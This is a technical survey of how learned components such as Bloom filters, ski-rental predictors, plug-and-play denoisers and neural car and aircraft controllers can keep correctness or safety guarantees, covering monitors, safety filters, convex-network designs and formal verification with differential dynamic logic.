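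In a *learned* Bloom filter, a network gives each key a score. If the score reaches a threshold, the answer is "yes". Otherwise the answer comes from a backup, an ordinary Bloom filter that holds every stored key with a score below the threshold. The more stored keys the network recognizes, the fewer the backup has to hold. According to *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020), if the network recognizes half of them, the backup needs only about half the memory of a conventional filter.

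A learned Bloom filter never misses a stored key. If the key's score reaches the threshold, the filter returns "yes". If it doesn't, the filter still returns "yes", because the backup filter stores every key that scores below the threshold. A network that rejects every key only makes the backup as large as an ordinary filter.

The rate of false "yes" answers has no such protection. A key that isn't stored gets one if the network wrongly accepts it, or if the network rejects it and the backup makes a mistake. *Optimizing Learned Bloom Filters by Sandwiching* (2018) models the total rate as

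F + (1 − F) × B,

where F is the network's rate and B the backup's. If both are 0.5%, the total is 0.5% + 99.5% × 0.5%, or about 1.0%. If users start to look up keys that resemble the stored ones and the network's rate rises to 20%, the total becomes 20% + 80% × 0.5% = 20.4%. The backup can't help, because it never sees the keys that the network accepts.

An ordinary Bloom filter has a single false-positive rate that applies to all lookups, provided that nobody chooses them by studying the filter. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (2019) stresses that a learned filter's false-positive rate is defined only for a particular set or distribution of queries. A rate measured on last month's lookups may therefore not hold if the queries change.

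The two papers on sandwiching propose putting another ordinary filter in front of the network to remove most of the unstored keys. They introduce it to save memory, but it also limits how many false positives a bad network can cause. If the first filter lets through 5% of unstored keys, the false positive rate in the example falls from 20.4% to about 1.0%, and it can't exceed 5% even if the network accepts every key.

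The proof that no key is missed holds only if the data and the network are both fixed before the backup is built, as *Algorithms with Predictions* points out. This condition is easy to break by accident. If engineers retrain the network but keep the old backup, the new network may reject a key that the old one accepted. The old backup doesn't contain that key, so the filter misses it. The same could happen if two computers round the network's scores differently and a key's score is close to the threshold.

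### Safety filters and backup controllers

Machines that move use the same pattern. In the *Simplex* architecture, a monitor checks a learned controller and switches to a simple, verified backup controller when necessary. Zheng and colleagues recommend this architecture for vehicles and drones that rely on large AI models. *Shielding* filters individual actions. It blocks or changes any action that could lead to an unsafe state and otherwise leaves the learned controller in control.

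Both designs rely on the same argument. A state is recoverable if the backup, starting from there, keeps the system safe forever. The filter allows the network's action only if every state it could lead to is recoverable. Otherwise the backup acts, and from a recoverable state the backup leads only to recoverable states. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in recoverable states, all of which are safe.

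For the car with the weaker brakes, travelling at 20 metres per second, the filter must allow acceleration only with at least 42.8 metres of free road. With such a filter, the car is safe even if the network chooses between braking and accelerating at random. (Finding the recoverable states of a real machine takes a proof of its own.)

The filter, however, has to assume a good deal about everything except the network.

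The filter's guarantee depends on its model of the machine being right. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared instead of the 5 in the model. The filter allows the car to accelerate with 42.8 metres of free road, and the car then hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second, even though the backup brakes as hard as it can.

The guarantee also assumes that the filter receives the true state. If the filter takes its distances from the same camera network that feeds the controller, it protects the car from bad decisions but not from bad estimates. Zheng and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect a problem only if the system gives it the relevant information. Some properties that engineers can prove in advance can't be checked while the machine is running, because they depend on hidden physical states or future behavior, or take too long to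 compute.

Engineers often choose the exact point of intervention by testing. Zheng and colleagues recommend such tests but caution that a threshold obtained this way has empirical support but no formal guarantee.

Finally, the backup has to work whenever the filter switches to it. A drone that falls back on hovering is safe only while its battery lasts, so the definition of a recoverable state must include the battery charge. Otherwise, the proof holds only for a drone with unlimited power.

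Even when all of this holds, the machine may make as little progress as the airplane with the TaxiNet monitor. If the network keeps outputting actions that the filter rejects, the backup controls the machine the whole time. Backups usually perform worse than the controllers they replace, because engineers make them simple enough to verify.

### Ski rental with a predicted season

In the examples so far, a specified step guarantees that a result is correct or that a machine is safe. A specified step can also limit cost. Computer scientists study this in *algorithms with predictions*, where the standard example is ski rental. Renting skis costs 1 per day and buying them costs 100. The skier doesn't know how long the season will last and has to decide each day whether to keep renting or buy.

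A skier who knew the length of the season would rent throughout if it were shorter than 100 days and buy on the first day if it were longer. Without knowing this, the skier can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. If the season lasts that long, this costs 199 instead of 100, just under twice the optimum. No fixed rule can guarantee a factor below 2 for every purchase price.

Now a network predicts the length of the season. A skier who relies on the prediction alone has no guarantee. If the network predicts 50 days and the season lasts 1,000, the skier rents to the end and pays ten times the optimum, and this factor grows with the length of the season.

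Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, give a rule that limits the damage. It has a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ means more trust in the prediction. For a purchase price of 100 and λ = 0.5, the rule is:

- If the network predicts 100 days or more, buy at the start of day 50 (λ × 100).
- If it predicts fewer than 100 days, buy at the start of day 200 (100/λ).

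If the network correctly predicts a long season, the skier rents for 49 days and then buys, paying 149 in total. That is 1.49 times the optimum of 100. If the network correctly predicts a short season, the skier rents throughout and pays the optimum. The skier therefore never pays more than 1.5 times the optimum when the prediction is correct.

Even if the prediction is wrong, the skier never pays more than 3 times the optimum. If the network predicts a long season, the worst case is a season that ends on day 50, just after the skier buys. The skier then pays 149 instead of 50, a factor of 2.98. If the network predicts a short season, the worst case is a season that lasts 200 days or more. The skier rents for 199 days, then buys, and pays 299 instead of 100, a factor of 2.99.

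The skier pays at most 1 + λ times the optimum if the prediction is correct, and at most 1 + 1/λ times the optimum whatever the prediction. The worst-case guarantee still holds with the network, but at λ = 0.5 it weakens from 2 to 3 times the optimum. At λ = 0.1, the bound is 1.1 for a correct prediction and 11 for a wrong one. At λ = 1, both bounds are 2 and the prediction no longer matters.

Wei and Zhang proved in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) that no deterministic rule can improve either bound without worsening the other. Choosing the purchase day at random gives better bounds on the expected cost. For λ = 0.5, the randomized rule of Kumar and colleagues has an expected cost of at most 1.27 times the optimum after a correct prediction and 2.61 times after any prediction. The second bound is still weaker than the 1.58 guaranteed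 by the best randomized rule without predictions.

The problem remains when predictions are more detailed. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) lets the network predict a probability for every possible season length. Up to constant factors, a rule that loses at most √b when those probabilities are exactly right must risk losing b log b when they are wrong, where b is the purchase price.

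The rule uses only whether the prediction reaches 100 days, so a prediction can be far off without changing what the skier pays. If the season lasts 300 days and the network predicts 101, the skier pays 149, the same as with an accurate prediction. Some predictions on the wrong side of 100 are also harmless. If the network predicts a long season and it ends within 49 days, the skier has not yet bought and pays the optimum. If it predicts a short season and the season lasts up to 150 days, the factor is at most 1.5. As in the braking example, the network's average error is a poor guide to whether the system achieves the required outcome.

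Whether the network is worth using depends on how often it picks the correct side. If it does so with probability Q, the expected factor is at most 1.5Q + 3(1 − Q), which is below 2 when Q exceeds two thirds. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) describes earlier work that uses such a probability to choose the best λ. That calculation assumes the network's Q stays the same, but it may change from one winter to the next. The bound of 3 holds for any Q.

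### Why correctness survives more often than speed

Many correctness and safety guarantees require only that a specified step can always reject the network's output. A proof checker rejects a bad proof, a sampler stays where it is, and a safety filter brakes. But rejecting bad outputs doesn't produce the good ones the system needs to find a proof, reach a new region or get to a destination. Correctness therefore tends to hold for every network, while speed, progress and average performance depend on which network is used.

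The exceptions are systems whose specified part can do the whole job by itself within a known amount of money or time. The skier can buy skis without using the network's output, and the sampler can use a conventional proposal for some of its steps. This limits the skier's spending and the sampler's delay for any network. These limits are weaker than they would be without a network, but using one gives each system a chance to do better. No similar limit is available for the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had a slow but certain method of proving it.

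These designs also require a check that someone can write down. Precise rules define a valid step in a proof, but no formula determines whether a camera image shows a pedestrian. An engineer who wants this kind of guarantee for perception needs a second source of information, such as radar.

### Assumptions that remain

A guarantee that holds for every network output still depends on the rest of the system. The checker and the specification it checks against must both be correct. A backup must be ready whenever the system might need it. The network must affect the system only through the output it supplies for the replaced term.

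The last of these is easy to overlook because the proofs represent a network as a value, while a real network is a program running on a computer. Suppose the car's network shares a processor with the safety filter and sometimes slows it down, so that the filter acts every 0.5 seconds instead of every 0.1. At 20 metres per second, accelerating is then safe only with at least 54.4 metres of free road, so the filter's limit of 42.8 metres is too low. The network can then cause a crash even though the filter checks every action it proposes. A sampler has a similar weakness if engineers keep retraining its network on the samples it has just produced, because the proof treats q as fixed and retraining makes q depend on the sampler's history.

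Lean files can contain programs as well as proofs, and those programs run while Lean processes the file. Kumar's false disproof used one to send the kernel a definition that Lean would normally have rejected earlier. De Moura disagreed with suggestions to restrict such programs, because an attacker could also write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. In his view, the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, in its own process. The people who verified the Riemann proof ran the final checks on an exported copy that contained only data, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

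## Optimizers whose convergence depends on how the network is built

Rejecting bad outputs can protect correctness, but it can't make an optimizer converge. If an optimizer uses a network's output in every round and can't reject it, proving that it converges requires some property of the network itself. Image reconstruction is a useful example because researchers first tried to train networks to have the right property and later found a way to build it in.

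### Reconstructing an image from incomplete measurements

A CT scanner measures how much X-rays weaken along many lines through a body, and a computer has to work out the image from those measurements. In general, the measurements are y = Ax + noise, where x is the unknown image (a list of pixel values) and A is a known description of the scanner. Many different images may fit the same measurements, so the standard approach is to look for the image that minimizes

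f(x) + g(x).

Here f(x) = ½‖Ax − y‖² measures the misfit between Ax and the measurements y, and g is a *regularizer*, a formula that gives low values to plausible images. A common choice adds up the differences between neighboring pixels.

*Proximal gradient descent* repeats two steps:

1. Move the image x downhill on the misfit, to z = x − η∇f(x), where η is the step size.
2. Replace z with the image u that minimizes ηg(u) + ½‖u − z‖².

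The second step applies the *proximal operator* of ηg, which lowers the regularizer without moving far from z. For a single pixel with ηg(u) = |u|, it turns 3 into 2 and 0.4 into 0. On whole images, it acts much like a denoiser.

Suppose g is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The method then provably converges for any step size below 2/L, where L is the largest curvature of f.

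In 2013 Venkatakrishnan and colleagues replaced the proximal operator with a ready-made denoiser. Methods of this kind are called *plug-and-play*, and the denoiser D is now usually a trained network. One round becomes

x ← D(x − η∇f(x)).

This works well in practice. Networks remove noise better than hand-written regularizers, and engineers can use the same network for CT, deblurring and many other tasks.

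The old proof no longer applies because it relies on g, and the network comes without one. Often no suitable g exists. A smooth map can be a proximal operator only if its derivatives are symmetric, meaning that a small change in pixel 1 must affect output pixel 2 exactly as much as the same change in pixel 2 affects output pixel 1. *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge Even with Improperly Trained Denoisers* (Pritchard and Parhi, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the most common denoisers lack this symmetry.

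The algorithm may therefore not be minimizing anything. In that case it is also hard to monitor, because there is no objective whose value should fall. If the images oscillate from one iteration to the next, the run may be diverging or about to settle. Hurault, Leclaire and Papadakis (2022) found in *Proximal Denoiser for Convergent Plug-and-Play Optimization with Nonconvex Regularization* that DPIR, a leading plug-and-play method without a convergence guarantee, fails to converge in practice.

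### A limit on how much the denoiser may stretch

*Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge with Properly Trained Denoisers* (Ryu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves convergence without an objective. It shows that each round brings any two images closer together by at least a fixed factor, so all runs converge to the same image, wherever they start.

Their proof makes two assumptions. The curvature of the misfit f must lie between μ and L in every direction, with μ above zero. The denoiser minus the identity, D(x) − x, must have a Lipschitz constant of at most ε. The denoiser itself can then stretch distances by a factor of at most 1 + ε, and a whole round multiplies them by at most

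max(|1 − ημ|, |1 − ηL|) × (1 + ε).

Some step size brings this below 1 if ε is less than 2μ/(L − μ).

If μ = 1 and L = 5, ε must be below 0.5. With ε = 0.25, the denoiser may stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.25, so the data step must shrink them to less than 0.8 of their size, which it does for step sizes between 0.2 and 0.36. With a step size of one third, each round multiplies the error by at most 0.83, so the error falls tenfold within about 13 rounds.

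The iteration can diverge even with a step size of 0.1, which is below the classical limit of 2/L = 0.4. Suppose the denoiser is D(x) = 1.25x, which satisfies the condition with ε = 0.25, and the correct image is zero everywhere. In the direction where f curves least, the data step multiplies the error by 0.9 and the denoiser multiplies it by 1.25. The error therefore grows by a factor of 1.125 each round and is about ten times as large after 20 rounds. Shortening the step, the usual remedy for an unstable optimizer, makes the error grow faster here because a shorter data step shrinks the error less.

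Nobody would choose this denoiser, but the condition allows it, so a proof that relies only on the condition has to cover it.

The condition also fails when there are too few measurements to determine the image. Some change to the image then leaves every measurement the same, so f is flat in that direction and μ = 0. The limit 2μ/(L − μ) is then 0, so no positive ε is below it. The data step can't reduce an error in the flat direction, so it can't offset even a slight stretching of that error by the denoiser.

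Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem excludes super-resolution, which adds detail to a coarse image, and compressed sensing, which reconstructs an image from deliberately few measurements. These tasks are some of the main reasons to want a learned denoiser. They still tested their denoisers on MRI scans with only 30% of the measurements. On one brain image, the constrained network reached 19.82 decibels and the unconstrained one 19.59, on a scale where an increase of 10 decibels means one-tenth the mean squared error. The method can evidently work where the theorem doesn't apply, but it has no guarantee there.

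### Why such conditions are seldom verified

Even with enough measurements, someone has to show that the trained network satisfies the limit on ε. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so it is widely believed that no method can do it quickly for every network. Virmaux and Scaman proved this hardness for two-layer networks in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018). For three layers, even approximating the constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025).

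Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, proved that the exact constant is hard to compute even for convex networks with one hidden layer. Their result applies to networks that output a single number, not to the gradients of such networks.

However, a guarantee needs only an upper bound on the constant, which is easy to get by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. But this product grows quickly with depth. If each of 17 layers can stretch its input by a factor of 1.05, the bound is about 2.3.

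Engineers therefore try to control the layers during training. *Spectral normalization* estimates each layer's largest stretch and divides the layer's weights by it. Ryu and colleagues found that the usual version underestimates the stretch of convolutional layers, which most image networks use. They used the usual version to train a four-layer denoiser, aiming for a stretch of 1 in every layer, and measured 3.01, 2.96, 2.82 and 1.31. The upper bound on the stretch of those layers together is about 33 instead of the intended 1.

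Their improved version treats convolutions correctly but still only estimates how much each layer can stretch a vector. It uses power iteration, which applies the layer to a vector repeatedly until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. If it stops early, the estimate is too low. Pritchard and Parhi point out that running such procedures to the end for every layer throughout training would take too much computation, so people stop them early and get a heuristic. An engineer could still measure each layer's greatest stretch accurately once, after training, but this helps only if the product of those measurements is small enough.

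Ryu and colleagues also tested the condition on ε by measuring how much D(x) − x stretched the distances between images that came up during a run. Such a test can refute the condition but can't confirm it, because an untested pair of images may be stretched more. The test showed that BM3D, a popular denoiser that isn't a network, breaks even the looser limit of ε < 1 that applies to ADMM, another plug-and-play algorithm.

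Hurault and colleagues removed the need for μ to be positive. Their denoiser is D(x) = x − ∇g(x), where a network defines the function g, so the Jacobian of D is symmetric by construction. If ∇g has a Lipschitz constant below 1, D is the proximal operator of some function, and the algorithm has an objective again. It then converges even with too few measurements.

But training uses a penalty that only encourages a constant below 1. On noisy test images, Hurault and colleagues measured local stretches of up to 3.27 without the penalty and 1.19 with a weak one. A stronger penalty kept every measured value below 1 but reduced denoising quality by about 0.6 decibels at the highest noise level. They also checked the images the algorithm visited in their experiments. This is better evidence than most papers provide, although the theorem requires the limit to hold throughout a region, not just at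 the points visited.

Newer work has the same problem. The best plug-and-play methods start with a strong denoiser and weaken it as they run. *Convergent Plug-and-Play Image Restoration with Annealed Noise Levels* (Hurault, 2026) proves that several such algorithms converge. Some require a Lipschitz constant below 1, which a penalty again encourages but does not guarantee. Others allow a larger constant, but setting a safe step size requires knowing its value, which Hurault estimates from validation images.

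### Building the property into the network

A *learned proximal network* needs no such estimate. Fang, Buchanan and Sulam introduced the design in *What's in a Prior?* (2023), and Pritchard and Parhi extended it to more kinds of network and simplified the theory. The design uses Gribonval and Nikolova's theorem that a continuous map is the proximal operator of some function exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function. The denoiser is therefore the gradient of a network that is guaranteed to be convex.

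1. Build a network ψ that takes an image and outputs a single number. Allow no negative weights between one hidden layer and the next, and use an activation function (the simple curve applied to each unit) that is convex and never decreases. Adding convex functions with nonnegative weights gives a convex function, and such an activation keeps it convex. By induction over the layers, ψ is convex.
2. Add c‖x‖²/2 to the output, with c between 0 and 1. Pritchard and Parhi use 0.8. Call the sum Ψ.
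3. Use the gradient of Ψ as the denoiser. It has one value per pixel, so it is an image, and standard software can compute it.

To see why this gradient is a proximal operator, let Ψ*(u) be the largest value of ⟨u, z⟩ − Ψ(z) over all z, where ⟨u, z⟩ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel and adds up the results. Define the regularizer as

φ(u) = Ψ*(u) − ½‖u‖².

The proximal operator of φ at z minimizes φ(u) + ½‖u − z‖² over u. Expanding the square gives Ψ*(u) − ⟨u, z⟩ plus a constant. By the definition of Ψ*, this difference is at least −Ψ(z), with equality exactly when u is the gradient of Ψ at z. The denoiser outputs this gradient, so its output is the minimizer.

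The single pixel from earlier is a simple case. Let Ψ(z) be ½(|z| − 1)² when |z| > 1, and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 2 at z = 3 and 0 at z = 0.4, and the formula gives φ(u) = |u|, the regularizer used in that example.

The algorithm again has an objective, F = ηf + φ, and a short argument shows that F decreases. Let x be the current image and x′ the next.

- Since x′ is the minimizer in the proximal step, it does at least as well there as x: φ(x′) ≤ φ(x) − η⟨∇f(x), x′ − x⟩ − ½‖x′ − x‖².
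- Since the curvature of f is at most L: ηf(x′) ≤ ηf(x) + η⟨∇f(x), x′ − x⟩ + ½ηL‖x′ − x‖².
- Adding the two gives F(x′) ≤ F(x) − ½(1 − ηL)‖x′ − x‖².

If η is below 1/L, F falls whenever the image changes. F has a lower bound, so the changes must shrink toward zero. Shrinking changes don't guarantee that the images converge, since steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also shrink to zero but add up to an infinite distance. Pritchard and Parhi rule this out with the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, a regularity condition that holds for networks built from the usual activation functions. The images then converge to a critical point of F, where its gradient is zero.

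The only number left to check is L, which belongs to the specified part. Engineers can calculate it from the scanner's description. The proof doesn't use μ, so it also covers cases with too few measurements.

For L = 5, steps below 0.2 are allowed, including the step of 0.1 at which the iteration with the denoiser D(x) = 1.25x diverged. That denoiser is also the gradient of a convex function, 0.625x², and the formula gives its regularizer as −0.1x². In the direction where f curves least, the objective is F = 0.05x² − 0.1x² = −0.05x², which has no minimum. F falls in every round, as the inequality requires, while the error grows without limit.

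The activation functions in a learned proximal network have limited slopes, so ψ grows at most in proportion to the size of its input. Far from zero, the denoiser therefore behaves roughly like cx with c below 1, and φ rises steeply enough to give F a lower bound. The network may still increase the distance between some pairs of inputs.

The convergence proof does not depend on how the network was trained, including the training images, loss function and length of training. It would also hold for a network with random weights of the permitted kind. The assumption about the network is easy to verify by checking that the restricted weights are nonnegative.

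The restrictions on the network's design may prevent it from learning some useful denoisers. Fang and colleagues argue that a large enough network of this kind can represent any continuous proximal operator, but Pritchard and Parhi cite evidence that convex networks are restrictive in practice.

### Changes that preserve or void the guarantee

The proof's assumption must hold for the whole map that the algorithm applies, which may include more than the network. For large CT images, Fang and colleagues trained a network on 128 × 128-pixel inputs, applied it to overlapping windows of the larger image, and averaged the results. Pritchard and Parhi point out that this combined map is neither a learned proximal network nor a proximal operator, so the convergence guarantee does not apply, even though the network itself satisfies the assumption.

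In an image with three pixels in a row, one window might cover pixels 1 and 2, and another pixels 2 and 3. The output for pixel 2 is then the average of two results, which halves the influence of pixel 1 on it. The output for pixel 1 comes from a single window, so pixel 2 keeps its full influence there. The derivatives are no longer symmetric, so no objective exists. The symmetry would survive if every pixel lay in the same number of windows, but pixels near the edge of an image usually lie in fewer.

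Pritchard and Parhi avoid the problem by training networks for full images, with 320 × 320 pixels for MRI and 512 × 512 for CT.

Another common adjustment, used when a denoiser smooths too much, is to mix its output with its input, for example 30% denoised image and 70% original. Pritchard and Parhi prove that the mixture is also a learned proximal network, with a smoother and weaker regularizer. The algorithm therefore still converges, but to a critical point of a different objective.

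### Guarantees for an ideal denoiser

One can also prove convergence for a perfectly trained denoiser. If a network is trained to minimize mean squared error, the perfect version outputs the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. Gribonval showed in 2011 that this denoiser is a proximal operator when the noise is Gaussian.

Pritchard and Parhi (2025), in *Nonasymptotic Convergence Rates for Plug-and-Play Methods With MMSE Denoisers*, proved how fast proximal gradient descent converges with an MMSE denoiser. After K rounds, the smallest gradient of the objective so far is at most a constant divided by √K, so making it ten times smaller may take a hundred times as many rounds. The theorem requires L to be below 1, which can be achieved by rescaling the misfit.

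The same rate holds for learned proximal networks. Engineers can build a learned proximal network, whereas the ideal denoiser for real images would require the exact probability of every possible clean image. A trained network only approximates that denoiser. No network satisfies the assumption that it is the ideal denoiser, just as none satisfies the assumption in the braking example that the estimate equals the true distance.

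A close approximation may not be enough either, because the proof depends on slopes, and two functions can have nearly equal values everywhere but very different slopes. The 2025 experiments used trained networks, and the gradient fell at about the predicted rate over 1,000 rounds of CT reconstruction. This is good evidence about how those networks behave on those images, but the theorem doesn't cover those networks. Hurault lists the effect of imperfect training on such guarantees as an open problem.

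### A converged image can still be wrong

An algorithm can converge to a critical point of a learned objective and still produce the wrong image. The network defines the regularizer, so its weights largely determine what the algorithm converges to, even though they don't affect whether it converges. With random weights, the algorithm would still converge, but to a critical point of a meaningless objective.

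Trained networks have this problem too. In Pritchard and Parhi's CT experiments, the reconstructions eventually got worse as the algorithm kept running, and they show results for the plain method after only 10 rounds, compared with 100 for MRI. They don't know the cause. The theorem still holds in these runs, but anyone who waited for convergence would get a worse image than someone who stopped early. (Optimizers can also exploit errors in a learned objective more generally.)

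Herfeld, Denis de Senneville and colleagues (2025), in *From the Gradient-Step Denoiser to the Proximal Denoiser*, varied the strength of the denoiser in similar algorithms. The runs converged at every strength they tried, but when the denoiser was much too weak or too strong, the final image was further from the true image than the starting image was.

Two runs with the same guarantee can also give very different results. Hurault removed a 64 × 64 pixel square from the middle of face photographs and filled it in with several algorithms. No measurement constrains those pixels, so their content has to come from the network and the starting image. Proximal gradient descent reached 20.03 decibels with a denoiser of constant strength and 25.09 with one that weakened over time, a threefold difference in mean squared error. Hurault notes that the guarantee, which both versions share, doesn't exclude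 poor critical points.

Methods without a guarantee can produce better images than methods with one. In the deblurring tests by Hurault and colleagues, DPIR, which has no guarantee, scored 31.93 decibels at the lowest noise level. The best algorithm with a guarantee, an earlier method by the same researchers, scored 31.70, and their provably convergent version of proximal gradient descent scored 30.57.

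Training does affect whether the learned objective is the right one. Fang and colleagues note that the regularizer implied by an ideal mean-square denoiser can differ drastically from the true probabilities of images. They propose a different loss function and prove that, in the limit, minimizing it recovers the correct regularizer. This result assumes that training succeeds, which again nobody can verify from the network's design.

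## Controllers checked against a proven set of safe actions

Convergence proofs for learned proximal networks depend on restrictions on how the network is built. A controller is often an ordinary network that has already been trained, so any proof about it has to come after training.

One approach first defines an *envelope*, which gives, for each state, a set of actions proved safe without reference to the network. The controller may choose freely among these actions to improve comfort, speed or fuel use. If a second proof shows that the network never chooses an action outside the envelope, the system is safe and needs no run-time filter. The first proof requires a theorem prover that can reason about motion, and the second requires a program that can analyze a network's weights.

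### Proving an envelope safe for unlimited time

*Differential dynamic logic*, or dL, describes machines whose software acts at separate moments while physical quantities change continuously. It represents such a machine as a program that can set a variable, pick an arbitrary value, test a condition, let time pass under a differential equation, and repeat these steps. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one.

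Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the logic with a toy car whose position p must stay above 0, as if there were a wall at 0. Its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The program has three steps:

1. Choose any v for which p + Tv > 0.
2. Move at velocity v for at most T seconds.
3. Go back to step 1, any number of times.

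Suppose p is positive at the start of a pass through this loop. If v is positive or zero, p doesn't shrink. If v is negative, p is lowest at the end of the pass, where it is at least p + Tv, with p taken at the start. Step 1 made that sum positive, so p stays positive throughout the pass. By induction, the condition p > 0, called the invariant, holds however long the car drives.

With T = 1 second and the car 50 metres from the wall, the envelope permits every velocity above −50 metres per second. For more realistic vehicles, the condition on each action includes a stopping distance, as in the braking example. People can write such conditions by hand, but *CESAR* (2023) presents a method that derives them automatically by searching for a controllable invariant, a set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system safe forever.

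### Why the proof carries over to the network

Suppose a network chooses v in step 1, and its choice satisfies p + Tv > 0 whenever p > 0. Then every run of the car with the network is also a run of the original program, because step 1 could have picked the same velocities. The safety proof covers all runs of the original program, so it covers these too. In dL, this relation between two programs is called *refinement*.

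Replacing the envelope with a network removes runs, so a claim that held for every run still holds, but a claim that some run exists may become false. Suppose the toy car should park within 1 metre of the wall. The envelope allows this, because v = −p/2 halves the distance every second and brings the car from 50 metres to 0.8 in six seconds. But the envelope also allows v to be 0 at every step, so a network that always outputs 0 passes the check and leaves the car 50 metres from the wall.

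A liveness property, such as eventually reaching a goal, would carry over to the learned controller if every run the envelope allows had that property. Useful envelopes seldom meet this condition because they also allow overcautious actions. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) considers a car that must reach a goal without passing it. Standing still is safe but never reaches the goal, while constant acceleration reaches the goal and then passes it. The paper's proof therefore bounds the velocity from above for safety and from below for progress.

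In dL, a run that fails a test is discarded, so a claim about every run is true of a program whose runs all fail. This makes it easy to prove a worthless guarantee. Suppose an engineer models the system as "the network picks v, then test p + Tv > 0", and the network outputs −100 metres per second when the car is 50 metres from the wall. The test fails and no run continues, so the formula "p > 0 after every run" is true, even though the real car hits the wall after half a second.

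To pass the check, the network must output a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant. The envelope must permit at least one action in each of those states, or no network could pass. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) uses the term *nonblocking* for a controller whose finite paths can all continue forever.

### VerSAILLE: turning the envelope into a question about the network

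Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, made this argument into a general method, VerSAILLE:

1. Prove the envelope safe in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, and keep the invariant from the proof.
2. Use an existing technique, ModelPlex, to derive a monitor formula from the envelope. It relates the state before a decision to the action chosen, and any action that satisfies it is one the envelope permits.
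3. Ask a network verifier whether any input satisfies the invariant and makes the network's output violate the monitor formula.
4. If there is no such input, the system with the network is safe for unlimited time.

For the toy car, step 3 checks whether the network can output a v with p + Tv ≤ 0 for any p > 0. The verifier doesn't have to analyze the car's motion, because step 1 already covers it.

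dL is a logic for reasoning about programs, so a claim about the car with the network also has to express the network as a program. Teuber and colleagues therefore define a *mirror* of the network, a dL program that computes the same function. Nobody has to work through the mirror by hand, because they prove that if the verifier finds no violation, the original safety formula still holds when the mirror replaces the envelope. The theorem covers networks with most common activation functions.

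The network's output has to be right in every state inside the invariant, including states that never came up in training. Its output doesn't matter in states where a crash is already unavoidable, because the system never reaches them from a permitted start.

This requirement may still be stronger than the weakest assumption. A network can fail the check without the system ever crashing, either because the envelope excludes some safe actions or because the network chooses badly only in states that its other choices never lead to.

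### Mosaic: conditions with squares in them

The formula for stopping distance includes the square of the speed, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed logical form. Mosaic, the second half of the work by Teuber and colleagues, makes these verifiers usable for conditions with such squared terms.

It first encloses each polynomial between straight-line bounds. Suppose a car needs at least v²/10 metres of free road, and the bound is a straight line that rises from 10 metres at 10 metres per second to 40 metres at 20. At 15 metres per second, the line requires 25 metres, although 22.5 are enough. A network that meets the linear condition therefore also meets the original one. If the network leaves 24 metres at that speed, the linear check raises a false alarm, because 24 metres is safe.

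Mosaic then divides the input space into regions, each with its own set of linear conditions, and passes one query per region to an ordinary verifier. In the collision-avoidance study below, it needed about 19,000 queries, whereas expanding the formula into every combination of its conditions could have produced up to 39 trillion.

The last step removes the false alarms. The networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so each network is piecewise linear. Around any suspected violation, the network reduces to a single linear formula. The only unknowns are then the controller's few inputs, so an exact solver can test the original polynomial condition there. As a result, Mosaic reports a violation exactly when one exists, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of units.

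### Results for airborne collision avoidance

The main test used networks for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft. The networks, each with six hidden layers of 45 units, advise a pilot to climb, descend or refrain from either, and should issue as few alerts as possible. The envelope came from an earlier dL proof by Jeannin and colleagues.

Teuber and colleagues analyzed every case in which the other aircraft flies level, is at most 8,000 feet higher or lower, and is 6 to 40 seconds away from a near collision. The outcome depended on the previous advisory:

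| Previous advisory | Result | Unsafe regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | 0.28 |
| Descend, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent, 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
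| Strengthen climb, 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the pilot is already climbing on the network's advice when the network switches its advisory to a steep descent. A near collision follows six seconds later, and a different advisory would have prevented it.

The first violation was found within 2 to 83 minutes, and the rest of the time went into finding all the others. A complete list is useful for retraining or deciding where a fallback should take over. The counts don't measure risk, though, because a violating region may be tiny or rarely visited.

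The two safe results do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict". A partial search also found violations after the two advisories they do cover, when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. The result for "do not climb" needed Mosaic's exact last step, because the linear bounds alone produced false alarms.

### Two highway controllers that failed

Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to a simulated car that must not hit the car ahead. Their first network drove flawlessly in its training simulator, but the verifier listed 14,917 unsafe regions in 3.6 hours. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. The car could have avoided all 538 crashes in ordinary traffic by braking.

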